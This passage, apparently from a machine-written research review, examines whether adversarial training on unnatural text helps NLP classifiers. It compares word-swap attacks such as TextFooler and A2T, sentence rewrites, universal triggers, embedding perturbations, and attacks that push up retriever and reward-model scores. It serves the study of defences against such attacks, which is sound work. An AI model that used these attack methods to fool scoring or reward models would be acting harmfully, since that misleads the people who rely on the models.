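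Morris and colleagues came even closer to varying quality alone, because they compared TextFooler with their own stricter version of it. From 9,595 one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful adversarial examples and the stricter version produced 825. They added each set once to the original training data, trained BERT for ten epochs, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The TextFooler examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the stricter ones slightly raised it. They then attacked the retrained models with both methods and found that neither set had made a significant difference to robustness.

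Clean accuracy differed in the direction the argument predicts, but TextFooler's set of adversarial texts was nine times as large as the stricter attack's. It made up 43% of the enlarged training set, against 8% for the stricter attack's. If every adversarial text did the same small amount of harm, TextFooler's set would have done nine times as much, whatever its quality. The difference in size can't explain the small gain from the stricter texts, though that gain may be within the variation between runs.

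The two sets also came from different reviews. The stricter attack succeeded only where one or two close synonyms were enough, so its 825 texts come from reviews the classifier was already close to misclassifying. A fair comparison would use the TextFooler versions of those same reviews, so that any remaining difference would come from the edits.

Wrong labels are another possibility. Morris and colleagues print one pair in which TextFooler turned "beautifully articulated portrayals" into "terribly jointed portrayals", and another in which it changed a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. Both original reviews were positive, and the altered versions would have kept that label in a training set. If one in ten of TextFooler's texts had changed meaning like this, the training set would contain over 700 mislabeled examples, almost as many as there are examples in the stricter set.

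The finding about robustness agreed with that of Alzantot and colleagues but contradicted that of Jin and colleagues, who reported that adversarial training helped. In an appendix, Morris and colleagues describe large differences in robustness between random starting points, and even between epochs of one training run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and seen an improvement by chance. The same could be true of any experiment here that relies on a single run.

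That explanation can't easily account for every positive result. Wang and colleagues, who built the anomaly detector, also ran ordinary adversarial training with BERT on the same kind of film reviews, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.7% to 35.2%. In the DistilBERT experiment it rose from 5.5% to 17.7%. One difference between the studies is that Dyrmishi and colleagues made new examples for every epoch, while Morris and colleagues added theirs once. A null result from adding examples once is therefore weak evidence that natural examples don't help robustness.

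### Unnatural texts that raised accuracy

Wang and colleagues also reported a result that directly contradicts the argument. They enlarged a training set of film reviews by randomly replacing 30% of the words in each review, each with one of its 50 nearest synonyms. In one condition, they used the new reviews without filtering them. In another, they deliberately selected artificial-looking texts by drawing new versions of each review until the detector flagged one as anomalous. These are the clean accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

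| Added texts | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Random swaps | 87.1 | 89.1 | 90.2 |
| Swaps the detector flagged | 88.3 | 89.5 | 90.4 |

All three models did best with the flagged texts. Wang and colleagues attributed this to greater diversity in the training data. The benefit shrank as the models got better, from 1.9 points for BERT to 0.3 for ELECTRA. The test set has roughly a thousand sentences, so BERT's extra 1.2 points from selection amount to about a dozen sentences, and ELECTRA's extra 0.2 to about two.

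These texts aren't strictly adversarial examples, because nobody selected them to fool the classifier. That makes them weaker evidence about adversarial training, but the off-manifold argument should apply to any training text that is unlike real sentences, however a program produced it.

These texts may not have been off the manifold. Nguyen and Luu found that the embeddings of film reviews with random synonym swaps were about as close to their learned manifold as those of untouched reviews. The detector may have picked out swaps that lay farther away, or only swaps with obvious traces of the synonym list. The result counts against the advice to avoid unnatural training text, but it doesn't refute the geometric claim, because nobody measured how far the texts were from the manifold.

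The paper's own adversarial training lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.2 points on long film reviews, 0.5 and 1.0 on two sets of short ones, and 1.7 on an entailment task. Random synonym swaps, which read no better, raised accuracy on one of the sets of short reviews. Searching for errors therefore seems to lower accuracy, most likely because the search tends to select replacements that change the meaning, since those are the easiest way to change a prediction.

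### Fluent words or faithful synonyms

The experiment that best separates fluency from meaning is in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), by Jin Yong Yoo and Yanjun Qi. Their attack, A2T, is fast enough to run throughout training. Like TextFooler, it replaces words with near-synonyms, but it ranks the words by the classifier's gradient, which takes a single pass through the network, and checks the sentence's meaning with a smaller language model.

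A variant called A2T-MLM differs only in taking its replacement words from BERT, as BERT-Attack does. Yoo and Qi expected A2T's synonyms to keep the meaning but sometimes produce incoherent text, and BERT's words to read smoothly but sometimes change the meaning. If examples are useful because they are fluent, training with A2T-MLM should work better than training with A2T.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa for one epoch on ordinary text, then for three epochs on a mixture of ordinary text and adversarial examples. Before each of those three epochs, they generated new adversarial examples by attacking a fresh 20% of the training data. They repeated every run with three random seeds. The table gives clean accuracy in percent on IMDB's long film reviews, MR's one-sentence film reviews, Yelp reviews, and SNLI's sentence pairs.

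| Model and training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 93.97 | 85.40 | 96.34 | 90.29 |
| BERT, synonyms (A2T) | 94.49 | 85.61 | 96.68 | 90.16 |
| BERT, words from BERT (A2T-MLM) | 93.05 | 83.80 | 95.85 | 87.87 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 95.26 | 87.52 | 97.26 | 91.56 |
| RoBERTa, synonyms (A2T) | 95.57 | 88.03 | 97.45 | 91.16 |
| RoBERTa, words from BERT (A2T-MLM) | 94.71 | 86.49 | 96.84 | 88.56 |

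Training on synonyms raised clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points in six of the eight cases, while training on the contextual words lowered it by 0.4 to 3.0 points in all eight. The largest losses were on SNLI, where MHA's language-model edits had made correct labels wrong. One would expect wrong labels to do the most harm on this task, because a small change of wording can turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

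The pattern was much the same in new domains. Yoo and Qi tested film-review models on Yelp reviews, Yelp models on film reviews, and SNLI models on another entailment set. Training with synonyms improved accuracy in six of eight cases, while training with contextual words lowered it in seven. The largest drop with synonyms was 2.2 points, for BERT trained on MR and tested on Yelp. With contextual words, the drop in that case was 5.3 points.

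The results for robustness are more mixed. On IMDB, synonym training lowered the A2T attack's own success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%. It also transferred to stronger attacks, lowering TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 66.0% and that of PWWS from 87.5% to 70.9%. It hardly transferred on the one-sentence reviews, where TextFooler's success rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%.

With BERT, training on contextual words mostly gave less protection than training on synonyms against TextFooler and PWWS. On Yelp, it raised TextFooler's success rate from 55.9% to 67.7%. With RoBERTa, contextual words gave more protection than synonyms against PWWS on all four datasets, though the difference was sometimes slight. They also gave more protection in seven of eight cases against BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT. As with the synonym attacks on DistilBERT, training worked best when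 the training and test edits came from similar sources.

Some of that protection may not be real. Yoo and Qi suggest that the contextual attack often produces texts whose correct label has changed, and that a model can look robust by getting such texts wrong. Training with the old labels would encourage this, because it teaches the model to keep its answer when the meaning has changed. Other attacks that alter meanings would then succeed less often, and the lower clean accuracy would be a side effect of the training.

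They also tried a fluent alternative that doesn't involve an attack. They paraphrased training texts by translating them into German and back, and added about as many paraphrases as adversarial training would have added adversarial examples. BERT's clean accuracy rose by 0 to 0.3 points. The A2T attack's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1% on IMDB, but by only 1 to 5 points on the other three datasets. Fluent text alone can therefore make a classifier somewhat more robust, but on long reviews the adversarial synonyms improved robustness about three times as much.

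### Rewriting whole sentences

Word replacement limits how natural an adversarial text can be, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a network to rewrite product reviews as if they were about a different kind of product. The network first learns to copy a review. A second network that recognizes product categories then steers it towards a new category, such as phones instead of kitchenware. The attack tries every available category and keeps the rewrite on which the sentiment classifier does worst. In one example, a review that began "amazing knife" became one that began "amazing case", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative.

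The rewrites had lower perplexity than those of TextFooler and the genetic attack under two of three language models, and TextFooler's was slightly lower under the third. But the rewrites aren't always good English. For example, "Good fluffy, southern mystery" became "good fabric, no thin".

The experimenters added texts from each attack to the training set, retrained the classifier, and tested it on 1,000 other texts from each attack, all of which had fooled the original classifier. The figures are accuracies in percent.

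| Training | Ordinary reviews | TextFooler texts | Genetic attack texts | CAT-Gen texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 49.3 |
| With TextFooler texts | 92.7 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 52.7 |
| With genetic attack texts | 92.2 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 51.2 |
| With CAT-Gen texts | 92.4 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 92.5 |

Training on the rewrites raised accuracy on other rewrites by 43 points but barely improved it against the two word-swapping attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack. Training on examples from either of those attacks helped against the other but hardly at all against the rewrites. These results fit the argument if the rewrites lie on the manifold and the word swaps lie off it, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a classifier learns to handle the kind of edit it has seen. Training on the fluent rewrites didn't improve ordinary accuracy more either. It added 0.5 points,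 compared with 0.8 for TextFooler's examples.

The first row of the table shows the same network retrained on ordinary reviews, with no adversarial training. It classified about 84% of the word-swapped texts correctly, although the original network had got all of them wrong. Most of those texts had fooled the original network only because of quirks in its training run, so there was little left for adversarial training to fix. The test texts were also chosen in advance, so an attacker who searched again against the retrained classifier would find more errors than the table shows.

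Half of the rewrites also fooled the retrained network. The experimenters took this as a sign that the rewrites expose deeper weaknesses, but some of the rewrites may have had the wrong label. The method assumes that changing the product category doesn't change the sentiment, and the experimenters didn't ask readers to check. For example, one negative review complained that a book was "lacking in good directions", and the rewrite said "covered in good directions", which a classifier may be right to call positive. If many labels were wrong, some of the 43-point gain came from learning those wrong labels.

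Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, tested sentence-level training on a larger scale, using five pretrained models and four datasets for Bangla sentiment classification. One of their attacks paraphrases a sentence with a language model, and another translates it into English and back. They trained classifiers on texts from each of these attacks and on texts from all their attack families combined, then attacked the classifiers again. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over models and datasets.

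| Attack | Paraphrase training | Back-translation training | Training on the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

A fifth attack, which replaces single words with suggestions from a multilingual language model, succeeded less than half a percent of the time regardless of how the classifier was trained.

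Training on the union gave the lowest attack success rate in every row, so adding other kinds of text to the paraphrases didn't reduce robustness, even against paraphrases. Ahmed and colleagues also concluded that training on one attack lowers the success of others, but the table can't show that because it omits models without adversarial training. A comparison of fluent with less fluent examples would also need results for training on TextFooler or BAE alone, which the table doesn't include.

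The differences between the columns are small, at most 4.5 points, and come from a single random seed. Training on paraphrases even protected slightly less against paraphrases than training on back-translations did. The choice of pretrained model mattered far more. After the same kinds of training, BAE succeeded against 40.2% of correctly classified texts with one model and 64.2% with another.

### Grammatical triggers

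A universal trigger is a short phrase that changes a classifier's answer when an attacker puts it in front of almost any text. Earlier searches produced triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes". In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for triggers that resemble English. Their search proposes 100 candidate words for each of three positions. It keeps only combinations that follow common patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalizes phrases to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. One result, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", made a sentiment classifier label most positive film reviews as negative.

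They then alternated between attack and defense for 100 rounds. In each round they generated new triggers, put them in front of training sentences, and trained the classifier for up to five epochs. Before these rounds, the classifier labeled 82.5% of negative reviews correctly without a trigger and 3.0% with one. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 12%.) Training on a mixture of original and triggered sentences raised accuracy with triggers to 32.9% but lowered accuracy without them to between 78% and 79%. Training on triggered sentences alone raised both, to 48.8% with triggers and 83.9% without.

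Arockiaraj and colleagues took the last result as a sign that triggered sentences make the training data more diverse. But both figures cover only negative reviews, because the attack turns negative predictions into positive ones. A classifier that had become more likely to predict "negative" would score higher on both, even if it had learned nothing about triggers. Accuracy on positive reviews would show whether this happened, but they don't report it for the retrained classifiers.

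The experiment also has no classifier trained on ungrammatical triggers for comparison, so we can't attribute the gain to grammar. Grammatical triggers also have a drawback as training data. A reader would skip over "zoning tapping fiennes" as nonsense and judge the rest of the review. But a negative review that opens with "wondrously radiant vitality", another of their grammatical triggers, does contain some praise, so its label is less certain than it was without the trigger.

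## Training on perturbed embeddings that match no sentence

Misspellings, synonym swaps and paraphrases are all strings that someone could type. Another form of adversarial training leaves the text unchanged and shifts the word vectors inside the classifier. Because the model's vocabulary is finite, a slightly shifted vector almost never matches any word's vector, so the classifier trains on an input that no sentence could produce. If the off-manifold argument is right, this training should hardly affect clean accuracy, but in many experiments it has raised clean accuracy.

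### One step of the method

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the method from images to text. Write $s$ for the word vectors of a text joined end to end, $y$ for its correct label, and $p(y\mid s)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to that label. The perturbation is

$$r=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_{s}\log p(y\mid s)$$

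The gradient $g$ points in the direction that raises the correct label's probability fastest. The minus sign reverses that direction, and dividing by the gradient's length makes the step $\epsilon$ long. The trainer adds the loss on $s+r$, computed with the original label, to the ordinary loss and updates the parameters to reduce the sum. Each update uses a new $r$ computed from the current model.

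Suppose a text has one word with the vector $(0.6,\,0.2)$, and the classifier's score for "positive" is $3s_1-4s_2$. The score is 1, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73. If the correct label is "positive", $g$ points along $(3,-4)$, which has length 5. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the perturbation is $(-0.06,\,0.08)$, and the new input is $(0.54,\,0.28)$, with a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. The classifier trains on this input as a positive example, although probably no word has that vector.

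The score fell by 0.5, which is $\epsilon$ times the length of the weight vector $(3,-4)$. Training can therefore reduce the extra loss either by raising the score at the original point or by shrinking the weights, a form of smoothing that makes the score change less steeply. Training could also make the perturbation useless by lengthening the word vectors until a step of $\epsilon$ is negligible. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the vectors to a standard size.

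Random noise has a much weaker effect. An average IMDB review in their data had 239 words, each with a vector of 256 numbers, so $s$ had about 61,000 dimensions. In that many dimensions, a random step typically changes the score about 0.4% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

### Better accuracy on ordinary text

On IMDB, adversarial perturbations lowered a recurrent network's test error from 7.39% to 6.21%, or about 295 fewer mistakes in 25,000 reviews. Random perturbations lowered it only to 7.20%. Error also fell on the other four datasets, by between 0.11 points on encyclopedia articles and 1.1 points on one-sentence film reviews. Miyato and colleagues presented the method purely as a regularizer, because an attacker who can only submit text has no access to the word vectors.

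Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, extended the approach to pretrained language models. Their method takes several small steps instead of one:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right)$$

Here $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation $\delta_t$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings the result back within distance $\epsilon$ if it has gone farther. Computing each step also gives the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over all the steps and then updates the model once.

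BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. Its score rose by 3.7 points on one entailment task and 0.1 on film reviews, but fell slightly on a paraphrase task. The average for RoBERTa, a stronger model, rose from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues contrasted these results with those for image classifiers, where adversarial training had lowered accuracy on unaltered images by as much as 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet.

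These inputs are off the manifold if the test is whether any text could produce them, but they are close to real text by distance. After Miyato and colleagues rescale the embeddings, a typical word vector has a length of about 16 and a whole review's vector about 247. They found that $\epsilon=5$ worked very well, which is only 2% of the length of the review's vector. By the same rough arithmetic, replacing "good" with "bad" once would move the review by about 14, and most word swaps would move it by more than 5.

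The small steps also largely avoid wrong labels, because the words stay the same. Zhu and colleagues cited the difficulty of preserving labels as a reason for perturbing embeddings.

### Moving towards real words

If training inputs are more useful when they are closer to real text, perturbations that point towards real words should work better than unrestricted ones. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* by building each word's perturbation from the directions to its ten nearest neighbors in the vocabulary. The gradient determines each direction's weight. The table gives test error in percent.

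| Data | No perturbation | Any direction | Directions of real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
| Electronics reviews | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| Reuters news | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The restriction helped on four of the five datasets, though the difference on IMDB is only about ten reviews. Sato and colleagues had expected it to hurt, because it limits the possible perturbations. But they set $\epsilon$ to 15 for the restricted method and 5 for the unrestricted one, so some of the gain may come from the larger steps. The restricted perturbations usually mix several directions, so the perturbed embeddings end up between words. A version that used only the best direction, which is more like a real word swap, had 6.64% error on IMDB, worse than both full methods.

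In one example, the perturbation pushed "better" towards "worse". Replacing "better" with "worse" would have reversed the meaning, but a small step in that direction teaches the classifier to distinguish the two words. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) also steered perturbations towards nearby words, but changed only a few words per text.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, kept the perturbed vector among a word's synonyms. Their method, ASCC, replaces the vector of word $i$ with a weighted average

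$$\hat v_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th word on a list containing the original word and its synonyms. The attack searches for the weights that most disturb the classifier, and a penalty favors putting most of the weight on one word. They compared ASCC with perturbations in any direction and with a word-level version of HotFlip, which trains on actual swaps. The figures are accuracies in percent for a recurrent network on IMDB.

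| Training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Any direction | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Actual synonym swaps | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Mixtures of synonyms (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

Training on mixtures of synonyms made the classifier far more robust than training on perturbations in any direction. The mixtures also did better than actual word swaps, even though they match no sentence. Dong and colleagues found the same ranking for both attacks on all four networks they tested. They attributed the weakness of the swaps to HotFlip's search, which relies on a local estimate and often misses the worst case. Covering the attacker's options and searching them well seems to have mattered more than training on real words.

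The penalty is a cleaner test of closeness because it can be changed without altering the rest of the method. With a different network on IMDB, turning the penalty on raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%. A heavier penalty helped further against PWWS but lowered the other two figures, probably because it left the attack too little room to find hard cases. These results support moving the perturbed embeddings closer to real words, up to a point. They are weaker evidence about fluency, since a review may read badly when many of its words have moved towards synonyms at once.

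All of these methods lowered clean accuracy, including the unrestricted perturbations that had raised it for Miyato and colleagues. One reason may be that Dong and colleagues chose each method's settings for robustness. With BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but cut clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. Its training used the same synonym lists as the attacker. Nguyen and Luu retested ASCC on BERT with attacks that choose their own replacement words. Accuracy on IMDB rose only from 2.3% to 12.4% under TextFooler, and accuracy on news articles fell from 39.2% to 32.8% under PWWS.

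### Perturbed embeddings against edited text

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compares three approaches on BERT. The first adds rewritten texts that were not selected to fool the model, produced by a language model (SSMBA) or by back-translation. The second trains on word swaps from A2T, A2T-MLM or BERT-Attack. The third perturbs embeddings and has two versions. PGD-AT trains the model to predict the correct label on the perturbed input, while LDS only trains it to match its prediction on the original.

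They trained each model on either the one-sentence reviews of MR or the long reviews of IMDB. They then attacked it with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO, and also tested it on Yelp reviews. The attack columns give the average success rate of the four attacks, where lower is better. The other columns give accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Attacks, MR | Attacks, IMDB | Clean, MR | Clean, IMDB | MR model on Yelp | IMDB model on Yelp |
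|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.8 | 85.27 | 93.49 | 87.06 | 91.24 |
| SSMBA | 60.3 | 61.0 | 85.24 | 93.49 | 87.72 | 91.17 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 | 41.6 | 84.96 | 93.44 | 87.77 | 91.50 |
| A2T | 56.1 | 59.5 | 83.58 | 92.59 | 83.62 | 89.97 |
| A2T-MLM | 57.2 | 49.2 | 83.90 | 92.70 | 81.79 | 89.15 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.1 | 52.6 | 84.61 | 92.63 | 80.41 | 90.04 |
| LDS | 61.5 | 71.4 | 86.49 | 93.24 | 81.80 | 92.09 |
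| PGD-AT | 60.5 | 66.2 | 86.59 | 93.80 | 88.16 | 92.11 |

Every kind of word-swap training made the attacks less successful on average and lowered accuracy in all four clean columns. PGD-AT raised accuracy in all four columns, but it barely helped against attacks on MR and left the IMDB model easier to attack. The accuracy gains are modest, since 1.3 points on MR is about 14 sentences. LDS lost more than 5 points when the MR model was tested on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues suspected that some word swaps had made the labels wrong, which would explain why training on actual text hurt accuracy more than training on vectors that match no text.

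Back-translation gave by far the best robustness on IMDB and barely reduced clean accuracy. Its texts are probably the most fluent in the comparison, so this result gives some support for training on fluent text. But the argument for fluent text also implies that clean accuracy should improve, and it didn't.

As an exception to the averages, PGD-AT gave the best protection of all against the A2T attack on MR, lowering its success rate from 33.8% to 20.9%. But TextFooler's success rate on the same data rose from 82.1% to 87.8%. Only A2T uses the classifier's gradient to find the important words, so training that flattens the gradient may simply make A2T worse at finding them.

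Some of these results conflict with those of Yoo and Qi, whose A2T training made TextFooler less successful on IMDB and slightly raised clean accuracy. Here TextFooler's success rate rose from 80.6% to 86.5% and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Chance or differences in the training schedule may explain the conflict, and either would make the smaller differences in the table unreliable.

The methods also differ greatly in cost. On IMDB, ordinary training took 79 minutes, PGD-AT 158 and A2T about 1,600.

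### What happened to the neurons

Altinisik and colleagues examined individual neurons to check whether PGD-AT had improved what the model learned about language. They trained new BERT models to label words by part of speech instead of using sentiment classifiers, because the same word can appear in both positive and negative reviews. For each part of speech, they found the five most relevant neurons, listed the words that activated those neurons most, and counted how many of the words belonged to that part of speech.

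Among adjectives, 2 of 15 words matched after ordinary training and 6 of 10 after PGD-AT. For third-person verbs such as "believes", matches rose from 4 of 10 to 9 of 10. But for past-tense verbs they fell from 5 of 5 to none, and for adverbs from 9 of 10 to 6. Over all eight parts of speech in their table, 46% of words matched after ordinary training, 53% after LDS and 66% after PGD-AT.

They concluded that embedding perturbations improve accuracy by producing more specialized neurons, but the evidence for this is thin. When they predicted parts of speech from only the ten top-ranked neurons, accuracy was 34.2% for ordinary training, 38.6% for LDS and 35.3% for PGD-AT. PGD-AT had generalized best on reviews, yet it gained only about a point over ordinary training here. The neurons also came from models trained on a different task, so they can't show why the sentiment classifiers improved.

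### The size of the perturbation

The weak protection may come from very small perturbations. Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbations' length to 0.003. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) gives limits between 0.15 and 0.6 for *FreeLB*, which remains a common baseline. If both papers measure length in the same way, those limits are 50 to 200 times larger. A classifier that is stable only within a tiny distance of each training text would not necessarily withstand a synonym swap, which moves the embedding much farther.

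Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that larger perturbations can improve accuracy on both clean and attacked text. They ran FreeLB with more steps and allowed larger perturbations, and they gave no defense access to the attacker's synonym list. On news articles, this version raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 13.6 points above that of the best earlier defense. So training on inputs that match no sentence can protect against real word swaps, provided those inputs cover enough of the surrounding space.

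Recent work with classifiers is mixed. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) applies the one-step method to Bengali hate speech, aiming to make the classifier robust to typos and transliteration. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that one-step training collapsed on a set of comments labeled for toxicity. BERT's performance fell from 42.7% to 10.9% between the third and fourth epochs, and RoBERTa failed after the first. The paper attributes this to a few attention heads, components that combine information from different words, which dominated the gradient and which the model came to rely on too much.

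Rephrasing is a harder case for this kind of training. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) calls embedding perturbations "very crude proxies" for rephrasing and also trains on paraphrases from a language model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training on such perturbations doesn't reliably protect models that score texts against inserted content.

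### Why inputs that match no sentence can help

The gains in clean accuracy are evidence against the claim that a classifier learns little about real sentences from off-manifold inputs, at least when those inputs are close to real text. They don't show whether it learns anything from heavily garbled text, which may be much farther from real text. The usual explanation for the gains is smoothing. A classifier whose score changes gradually around each training text should give a similar new text a similar score.

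Zhu and colleagues measured smoothness by searching near each text for the largest possible rise in loss. Compared with ordinary training, FreeLB reduced the typical rise by 41% on an entailment task, 77% on a grammar task and 65% on a paraphrase task. But accuracy didn't follow smoothness closely. On the paraphrase task, the smoother model scored half a point lower. On the grammar task, a model trained with ordinary multi-step perturbations had about 21 times the rise of the normally trained model, yet scored about a point higher. Zhu and colleagues measured the rise only on texts that all the models classified correctly, which may hide part of the relationship between smoothness and accuracy.

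If smoothing is the cause, methods that keep predictions steady without an attack should work too. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging the logic of an argument separately from its content. The system scored 57.53 both with FreeLB and with a penalty on inconsistent predictions that takes less compute. Smoothing can also go too far. On one-sentence film reviews, Miyato and colleagues applied a variant that only requires consistent predictions to millions of unlabeled reviews. Error rose from 17.9% to 19.1%, apparently because training favored consistency over correct labels.

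Another reason is that the perturbations point partly along the manifold. In the flat two-coordinate example, where $c$ is the weight on the direction that real sentences don't use, the gradient is $(1,c)$. Once training has reduced $c$ to 0.1, 99% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold. Training then pushes the boundary away from the nearest sentences on both sides, and a boundary midway between the two classes usually makes fewer errors on new sentences than one that passes very close to a training sentence. Miyato and colleagues compared their method to support vector machines, which are designed to find such a boundary.

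Training can also move the sentences by changing the word vectors. In Miyato and colleagues' normally trained network, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbor of "good", because the two words appear in similar contexts, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. Dong and colleagues put word vectors learned with ASCC into a new recurrent network and trained it normally, keeping the vectors fixed. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard word vectors, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.1%. Most of the robustness therefore came from the positions of the word vectors.

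Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, removed each text's dominant direction from the token vectors in the model's last layer, without using any perturbed inputs. This improved robustness on most of eight datasets and left clean accuracy about the same. The drawing by Zhang and colleagues keeps every sentence in place and moves only the boundary, so it cannot show how training on an input that matches no sentence changes the vectors of words that appear in thousands of real ones.

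## Transfer tests on larger language models

Most of the classifiers described so far were recurrent networks or pretrained models about the size of BERT, which has 110 million parameters. Two more recent sets of experiments include models with 3 billion and 12 billion parameters. Both test how well a model trained on one kind of edit resists other kinds. If the off-manifold argument is right, unnatural training examples should protect a model well against similar attacks and poorly against fluent ones.

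### Models that score texts

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), by Manveer Singh Tamber, Hosna Oyarhoseini and Jimmy Lin, tests models that score text instead of labeling it. A retriever turns a search query and each passage in a collection into embeddings, and ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. A reranker reads the query and one passage together, which is slower, so it only reorders a short list. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The retriever was about the size of BERT, the reranker had 0.6 billion parameters, and the reward model had 3 billion.

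A scoring model makes an error when it scores a bad text above a good one. An attack on a retriever or reranker therefore starts from an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the edited passage ranks first. An attack on a reward model starts from a response that people rejected and succeeds if the edited response outscores the one they preferred.

Tamber and colleagues used three attacks of this kind. Scrambling inserts, deletes and swaps characters, and duplicates, deletes and swaps words. HotFlip replaces whole tokens. The third, called contextual swaps here, takes its replacements from a language model, as BERT-Attack does, and produces the most readable texts of the three. Each attack keeps the 16 most promising versions of a text, tries 16 further edits of each, and repeats this for up to 512 steps.

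To train on scrambling or HotFlip, they made one edit to each training text and penalized the model if the edit raised the score. They also trained models on perturbed embeddings, on texts with unrelated content inserted, and on paraphrases from a language model. The table gives the average number of edits contextual swaps needed after each kind of training, at the middle of three training strengths.

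| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 33.9 | 87.6 | 48.6 |
| Scrambling | 38.5 | 115 | 71.4 |
| HotFlip | 35.2 | 111 | 76.2 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 36.2 | 90.9 | 65.8 |
| Inserted content | 33.9 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| Paraphrases | 34.1 | 87.5 | 61.3 |

Training on scrambled text, the least natural material in the table, increased the number of edits that contextual swaps needed by 14% against the retriever, 31% against the reranker and 47% against the reward model. Training on paraphrases made almost no difference for the retriever and reranker, and increased the number by 26% for the reward model. Unnatural examples therefore gave some protection against a more natural attack, and more than fluent paraphrases did.

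Protection against the attack used in training was usually much greater. After scrambling training, a scrambling attack needed 2.2 to 2.6 times as many edits as before. HotFlip training gave the reranker and the reward model similar protection against HotFlip, but it increased the number of edits needed on the retriever by only 14%. The off-manifold argument predicts this difference between similar and dissimilar attacks, but the gains against contextual swaps are larger than the argument allows if those swaps stay on the manifold.

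Similarity between the edits can explain only some of this. HotFlip and contextual swaps both replace whole tokens, so HotFlip training should transfer to contextual swaps better than scrambling does, but it did so only on the reward model.

Stronger training mostly continued the trend. Tamber and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between training strength and the number of edits needed. It is 1 if stronger training always goes with more edits and 0 if the two are unrelated. For scrambling training tested against contextual swaps, the correlation was 0.68 on the retriever, 0.53 on the reranker and 0.67 on the reward model. For paraphrases, it was 0.20, 0.00 and 0.09.

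### Why count edits

At the middle training strength, contextual swaps eventually succeeded against every model more than 90% of the time. The strongest training brought the rate below 90% in only two cases, to 88.7% and 89.7%. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of which model is harder to attack, but the number of edits still varies.

A smaller attack budget would have exaggerated the difference in success rates and made it look as if training had nearly solved the problem. With 128 steps and a narrower search, scrambling succeeded 72.2% of the time against the ordinary retriever and 9.3% against the one with the strongest scrambling training. With the full search, the rates were 99.7% and 78.0%.

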